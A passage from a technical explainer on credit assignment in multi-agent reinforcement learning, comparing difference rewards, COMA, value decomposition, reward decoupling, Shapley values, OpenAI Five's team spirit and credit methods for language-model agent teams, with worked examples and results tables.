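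An idle agent gets no reward from its teammates' work, so that reward can no longer keep it idle. The agent must still try cleaning before it can learn that cleaning earns a reward.

G(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ) is hard to obtain because it is the result of a game that never took place. Yang and Liu point out that the trainer needs the reward function or a simulator to calculate it. With n agents, each joint action requires n extra evaluations, and in a long game each evaluation may require a new simulation.

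Wolpert and Tumer also considered subtracting the average result over all the actions an agent could have taken, weighted by how likely its policy was to choose each one. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) explains that this average gives the most learnable signal of any baseline that depends only on the other agents' actions. If agent 3 cleans half the time and eats half the time, the average total is 8, so cleaning gets +1 and eating gets −1.

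### Counterfactual baselines

COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, estimates this comparison with a learned value function instead of extra games. Jakob Foerster, Gregory Farquhar and others introduced it in 2018. Its value function, Q(s, a), predicts the group's return after the joint action a in state s. Agent i then learns from

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′ᵢ)),

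where the sum runs over agent i's possible actions a′ᵢ, and πᵢ(a′ᵢ) is the probability that its policy gives to each.

Training requires the state, every agent's action and the group's reward, but not separate rewards for each agent. During play, the agents need only their policies. The value function is hard to learn in large groups because there are so many joint actions. Seven agents with eight actions each have about 2.1 million in every state. A neural network can generalize across them, but it must still predict the results of combinations it has rarely or never seen.

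Yang and Liu argue that noise from other agents still grows with the size of the group under difference rewards and COMA. It need not grow when the agent's action doesn't affect the others' rewards, as in the apple example, but it can when many agents' actions interact or when the value function was trained on noisy team returns.

### Value decomposition

Value decomposition divides the group's predicted return into a part for each agent. The simplest version adds the parts:

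Q(s, a) = Q₁(a₁) + Q₂(a₂) + … + Qₙ(aₙ).

Each Qᵢ also depends on what agent i observes. Training requires only the team reward and adjusts the parts until their sum predicts the team's return. During play, each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own part. QMIX, which did poorly in the jungle game, can combine the parts in more complicated ways, as long as raising one agent's part never lowers the total.

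This restriction rules out some games that require coordination. In the stag hunt with h = 2, c = m = 1 and g = −4, the pair's total is 4 if both hunt, −3 if only one hunts and 2 if both forage. Hunting is better for the pair if the partner hunts and worse if the partner forages. But an agent that can't see its partner's choice ranks its two actions the same way in both cases, so neither the sum nor QMIX can represent the totals exactly.

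A short calculation shows what the sum does instead. If the partner hunts with probability p, the best additive fit rates hunting above foraging by

(4p − 3(1 − p)) − (−3p + 2(1 − p)) = 12p − 5.

Hunting looks better only when p exceeds 5/12, the same threshold as for an agent with a prosocial weight of 0.5. The decomposition shows each agent its average contribution, but it doesn't enlarge the basin of attraction of joint hunting.

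### Counting only the rewards an agent can affect

When the game already provides a separate reward for each agent, adding them up only to divide them again wastes information. Partial reward decoupling instead leaves out the rewards of agents that agent i can't influence. Kapoor, Freed and colleagues (2024), in *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization*, estimate how much better or worse than expected a step went with

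δᵢ = Σⱼ∈Rᵢ rⱼ + γVᵢ(next) − Vᵢ(now).

Rᵢ is agent i's relevant set, the agents whose expected future rewards its action can affect. Vᵢ predicts the return of that set, and γ discounts future rewards.

The method learns the relevant sets with an attention mechanism, a part of a neural network that weights its inputs. One network predicts each agent's return from all agents' states and actions. If the network gives agent i's action almost no weight when predicting agent j's return, agent i can ignore agent j's reward.

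Kapoor and colleagues checked the result in a navigation game with 24 agents in three teams of eight. An agent lost points only for colliding with its own teammates, and the network learned to give almost no weight to agents on other teams. In the simple noise model, limiting the sum to a team of eight lowers the noise ratio from 23 to 7. The measured gradients had fewer spikes in variance than in ordinary training on the group's total.

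A soft version multiplies each reward by its attention weight instead of including or excluding it. It did best in every test environment except one, where QMIX beat it. However, it can change the goal. If an action loses agent i 1 point and gains agent j 3, a weight of 0.3 on agent j's reward makes the action look like a loss of 0.1 to agent i. The soft weights then act like a reward weight matrix with too little sharing.

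Kapoor and colleagues handle games that provide only a team reward by dividing the return in proportion to the average attention each agent's action receives. This split is a heuristic, since attention measures how much the network uses an action, not how much the action helped the team. Decoupling also helps little when every agent affects nearly every other agent.

#### Waiting until an action can have an effect

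The dependence graphs that Le and Ta proposed in January 2026 also take account of time. Suppose agent 1 can affect only agent 2 directly, and agent 2 can affect agent 3. Agent 1's action can't change agent 3's state until two steps later, so any reward that agent 3 gets before then is noise. If Tᵢⱼ is the number of steps before agent i's action can reach agent j, then agent i learns from

Σⱼ Σₖ≥Tᵢⱼ γᵏ rⱼ(k),

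where rⱼ(k) is agent j's reward k steps after the action. If everyone is directly connected, this is close to the usual team return. If nobody is connected, it is agent i's own return.

The trainer needs separate rewards and either a known graph or a way to estimate one. Le and Ta train two models to predict agent j's action. One uses only agent j's state, while the other also uses agent i's state before and after the action. If the extra information reduces the uncertainty of the prediction by more than 10%, the action probably affected agent i, and the method connects the two agents in the graph.

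The method was tested in six foraging games with two kinds of proximal policy optimization, MAPPO and IPPO. The value function receives information about all agents in MAPPO, but only one agent's own observations in IPPO. Scores are averages over the middle half of the runs.

| Learner | Own reward | Shared reward | Learned dependence graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| MAPPO | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

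The learned graph did almost as well as a handwritten rule that connected agents within two squares of each other. It did not improve results in SMAClite, a simplified combat game based on StarCraft, although partial reward decoupling did well there in the 2024 experiments. The method estimates the graph from the effects of actions and ignores the effects of states, so it can miss some connections, such as when an agent blocks another's path by standing still.

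### Guidance from a model of the system

In engineering, trainers sometimes know roughly what an efficient outcome looks like. Descent-guided policy gradient, which Yang and Liu proposed in February 2026, uses this knowledge to tell each agent which way to move. Let x be the current state of the system, such as the load on each server, and x̃ an efficient reference state from an analytical model. Let zᵢ be the effect of agent i's action on x. The method combines two gradients:

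(1 − β) × ordinary policy gradient − β × guidance gradient.

The guidance gradient weights each action by (x − x̃) · zᵢ, the deviation from the reference in the dimensions that the action changes. Suppose an agent adds one unit of work to a server that has 2 units more than the reference. The product is 2, and the update makes the action less likely. If the server has 3 units less than the reference, the product is −3 and the action becomes more likely.

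In a one-step game about sharing limited resources, the variance of the ordinary gradient rose from 8.9 with five agents to about 5,700 with 1,500. The variance of the guidance gradient stayed near 2 from 100 agents onward. The proof that the combined variance stops growing uses the best β for each group size, which approaches 1 as groups grow. At a fixed β of 0.9, the value used for large groups in the main experiments, the ordinary gradient still contributes 1% of its variance, or about 57 with 1,500 agents in this game, so the combined variance keeps growing, though 100 times more slowly than the ordinary gradient's.

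In a job-scheduling task, the method performed about as well as MAPPO and IPPO with two agents. With ten agents, it scored −9.7, compared with −29.4 for MAPPO and −28.7 for IPPO, which trained 2.5 times as long. With 1,500 agents, training took about 35 minutes on a laptop, and the method did slightly better than a central scheduler using a standard rule.

Much of this advantage comes from information the other learners didn't have. The method assumes that moving toward the reference improves the group's reward, so someone has to supply a reference that does this. Queueing theory and power-system models can provide one, but a game like Cleanup has no ready-made equivalent.

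### Starting selfish and sharing more later

A simpler remedy lets agents learn basic skills mainly from their own rewards before they share more. OpenAI used it to train OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. Two teams of five play Dota 2, and each player controls a character called a hero. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define a hero's training reward as

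r′ᵢ = (1 − τ)rᵢ + τ × (team average),

where τ is the team spirit. The next table converts τ into the weights in W and the noise ratio from the simple model.

| Team spirit τ | Weight on own reward | Weight on each teammate's | Noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 |

Berner and colleagues ultimately wanted agents to act for the whole team, which corresponds to a team spirit of τ = 1. They found that a lower team spirit early in training reduced gradient variance and gave heroes a clearer signal for learning to fight individually. In small training runs of about a week, τ = 0 was best at the very beginning, but τ = 0.5 soon became the fastest at reaching higher skill levels. They expected τ = 1 to be best later in training but did not test this.

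OpenAI then trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch. Its team spirit started at 0.3 and began rising to 0.8 after 13 days. OpenAI planned to raise it to 1 but stopped training after about two months, when Rerun was winning over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. So agents didn't need to share rewards completely to reach this level of play. The result doesn't show that 0.8 is better than 1, because the two agents also differed in other ways.

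Partial sharing may also have caused Rerun's skill to fall when it began using a valuable item that drops to the ground when its owner dies, where a teammate or enemy can pick it up. OpenAI Five had encountered the item only after its team spirit reached 1. Berner and colleagues suspect that transfers of the item made rewards more variable. Transfers between teammates would matter less under full sharing, because they largely cancel out in the team average.

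The researchers also briefly tried drawing each game's team spirit at random from four values. They hoped this would encourage different styles of play but dropped it because it didn't seem to help. This is weak evidence about RUSP, since all five heroes had the same team spirit, knew its exact value and always had a common opponent.

Dota 2 is also a favorable case for starting with selfish rewards. Even at τ = 0, every hero got a reward when its team won or destroyed a building, and copies of a single network controlled all five heroes. In a social dilemma, selfish training may first teach agents to defect. In Willis and colleagues' Commons Harvest experiments, groups of agents overcame this only after much more reward sharing.

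### The Shapley value

The difference reward measures an agent's contribution when everyone else is present. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages the agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could join the group.

In the Cleanup example, suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 would collect 4, 2 and 0 apples if each worked alone. Agents 1 and 2 together collect 5, agents 1 and 3 collect 7, agents 2 and 3 collect 5, and all three collect 9. Agent 3 adds nothing in the two orders where it joins first. It adds 3 if it joins after agent 1 alone, 3 if it joins after agent 2 alone, and 4 in the two orders where it joins last. Its average over the six orders is 14/6, or about 2.3. The averages for agents 1 and 2 are about 4.3 and 2.3, so the three averages add up to the total of 9. The difference rewards are 4, 2 and 4, which add up to 10.

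An exact calculation requires the result for every possible group of agents. There are 8 possible groups for three agents, 1,024 for ten and over a million for 20, and each group may require a separate run of the game.

Dividing a reward by Shapley value can give an agent the wrong incentive. Suppose agent 3 eats instead of cleaning. It would collect 4 apples alone, and the total would be 6 with agent 1, 5 with agent 2 and 7 with both. Its Shapley value rises to 17/6, or about 2.8, although the group's total falls from 9 to 7. This happens because the Shapley value averages an agent's contribution over possible groups, including small ones in which cleaning helps few or no others, while the difference reward counts only the group that is actually playing.

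### Credit in language-model teams

SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?*, trains a planner that splits a question into parts and workers that use tools to answer them. Each agent's reward combines the correctness of the final answer, a bonus for valid tool use and a credit for its contribution. For worker m, the credit is

(1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − (the same score with worker m's part masked out).

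This is a difference reward, although the method's name refers to the Shapley value. It needs one extra evaluation per worker instead of one for every possible group. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, counting negative credits as zero.

With a model of 8 billion parameters, SHARP averaged 32.6 points on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 27.9 for a single agent trained by reinforcement learning and 30.8 for the best multi-agent baseline, which gave all agents the same reward. On one benchmark, accuracy was 47.0% without credit for either the planner or the workers, 47.6% with credit for the planner only, 48.0% with credit for the workers only and 50.8% with both.

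After training, 13% of worker calls helped the final answer and 4% harmed it. Removing any one of the other calls, which made up 83%, made no difference. Some of these calls may have been useful but redundant. If two workers find the same necessary fact, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero credit. The full Shapley value would give each worker half the credit.

Deshmukh and colleagues designed COSAC for teams whose members act one after another. Agent k's credit is the change in the expected team reward R once it has acted:

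Aₖ = E[R | a₁, …, aₖ] − E[R | a₁, …, aₖ₋₁].

This comparison keeps earlier actions fixed but lets later agents respond, so a planner gets credit for helping the programmer that acts after it. If the credits are exact, they add up to the change in expected reward over the whole sequence, so the method doesn't count any contribution twice.

To estimate the credits, COSAC sorts each agent's outputs into a few types and fits a formula that predicts the team reward from these types. It then samples what later agents might have done and scores the samples with the formula. The sampling requires the models to generate more text but requires no further evaluations of the true reward.

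In artificial tasks with 16 agents, the credit estimates had about one-thirtieth of the squared error of a method that gave every agent the same credit. In training, COSAC did slightly worse than shared credit with two agents but better with six or more. Its formula has the same weakness as value decomposition if it only adds up separate contributions. In a game where two agents scored when both chose odd or both chose even, this version learned more slowly than shared credit, but it learned faster once the formula included pairs of actions.

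Deshmukh and colleagues also trained teams of four small language models on ten science questions, using a team reward for individual correct answers, agreement on the correct answer, or an equal mixture of the two. The next table gives the average reward during training.

| Team reward | Shared credit | COSAC |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | 0.663 | 0.721 |
| Equal mixture | 0.689 | 0.747 |
| Individual answers only | 0.738 | 0.757 |

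Separating credit helped most when agreement counted. All four agents received the same reward in every row, so the experiment doesn't test different weights on an agent's own reward and its teammates'.

On ten programming tasks, COSAC raised the average reward during training from 0.867 to 0.948, which closes 61% of the gap to a perfect score. The size of the benefit is uncertain because a single task accounts for 81% of the gain, and without it COSAC closes only 24% of the gap. COSAC and the method it was compared with reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 runs, so COSAC mainly made learning faster.

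Shared rewards remain common in this field. As of May 2026, the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* lists 51 works with an identifiable type of reward. Ten of them use a shared reward, and 15 combine several types. According to the survey, its selection doesn't represent the whole field. A method can start from a shared reward and still divide the credit, as COSAC does.

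### Separate credit with unequal or random weights

Most of these methods assume that everyone has the same goal. With a reward weight matrix W, agent i instead has its own goal, the training reward r′ᵢ. Subtracting what this reward would have been under a default action gives a weighted difference reward:

Dᵢ(W) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ [rⱼ(a) − rⱼ(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ)].

The subtracted part doesn't depend on agent i's action, so the agent ranks its actions exactly as it would under r′ᵢ. In the Cleanup example, compared with standing idle, cleaning changes the three game rewards by (2, 2, 0) and eating changes them by (0, 0, 2).

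| Agent 3's weights | Cleaning | Eating |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish: 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Retained share of 0.6: 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Team reward: 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

As before, a retained share of 0.6 is too high for agent 3 to prefer cleaning. Separating credit makes the signal clearer but doesn't change the self-interest level s*, so agents that share too little may just learn to defect faster.

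The trainer needs row i of W, each agent's game reward, and how each of those rewards would have changed under the default action. The total reward alone isn't enough, because the weights apply to each agent's reward separately. The agents need none of this during play. But if they train separately, each has to find out how its action changed everyone else's reward, and observing what the others earned isn't enough for that.

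The other methods would need different changes. The adaptations below are inferences, because the experiments described here tested the methods only with a common goal.

| Method | Change needed for unequal weights | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| COMA | A value function for each agent's game reward, combined using W | More predictions to learn |
| Partial reward decoupling and dependence graphs | Multiply each reward that agent i counts by Wᵢⱼ | Finding out who affects whom |
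| Value decomposition | A separate decomposition of each agent's training reward | The agents no longer maximize one total |
| Descent-guided policy gradient | A reference state for each agent's goal | Analytical models usually give one efficient state |
| SHARP and COSAC | A separate result for each agent | Their tasks have one result for the whole team |

A schedule like team spirit needs no adaptation, since it already consists of a series of weight matrices.

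Weighted difference rewards would suit RUSP because the trainer already has W and every agent's game reward. But the value function would have to take the agents' actions as input and predict each game reward separately. The benefit could be large in episodes where an agent puts little weight on its own reward. The policy would still receive only noisy weights, so agents would still have a reason to watch each other.

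But the comparison must let other agents respond. In Baker's repeated prisoner's dilemma, a selfish agent that cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner loses 2 points now and gains 4 in the next round. If the trainer changed the agent's move but kept the partner's later moves fixed, the comparison would show only the loss of 2, and the agent would learn to defect. The trainer can fix the moves that others make at the same time, but has to replay the later rounds or predict what the others do in them.
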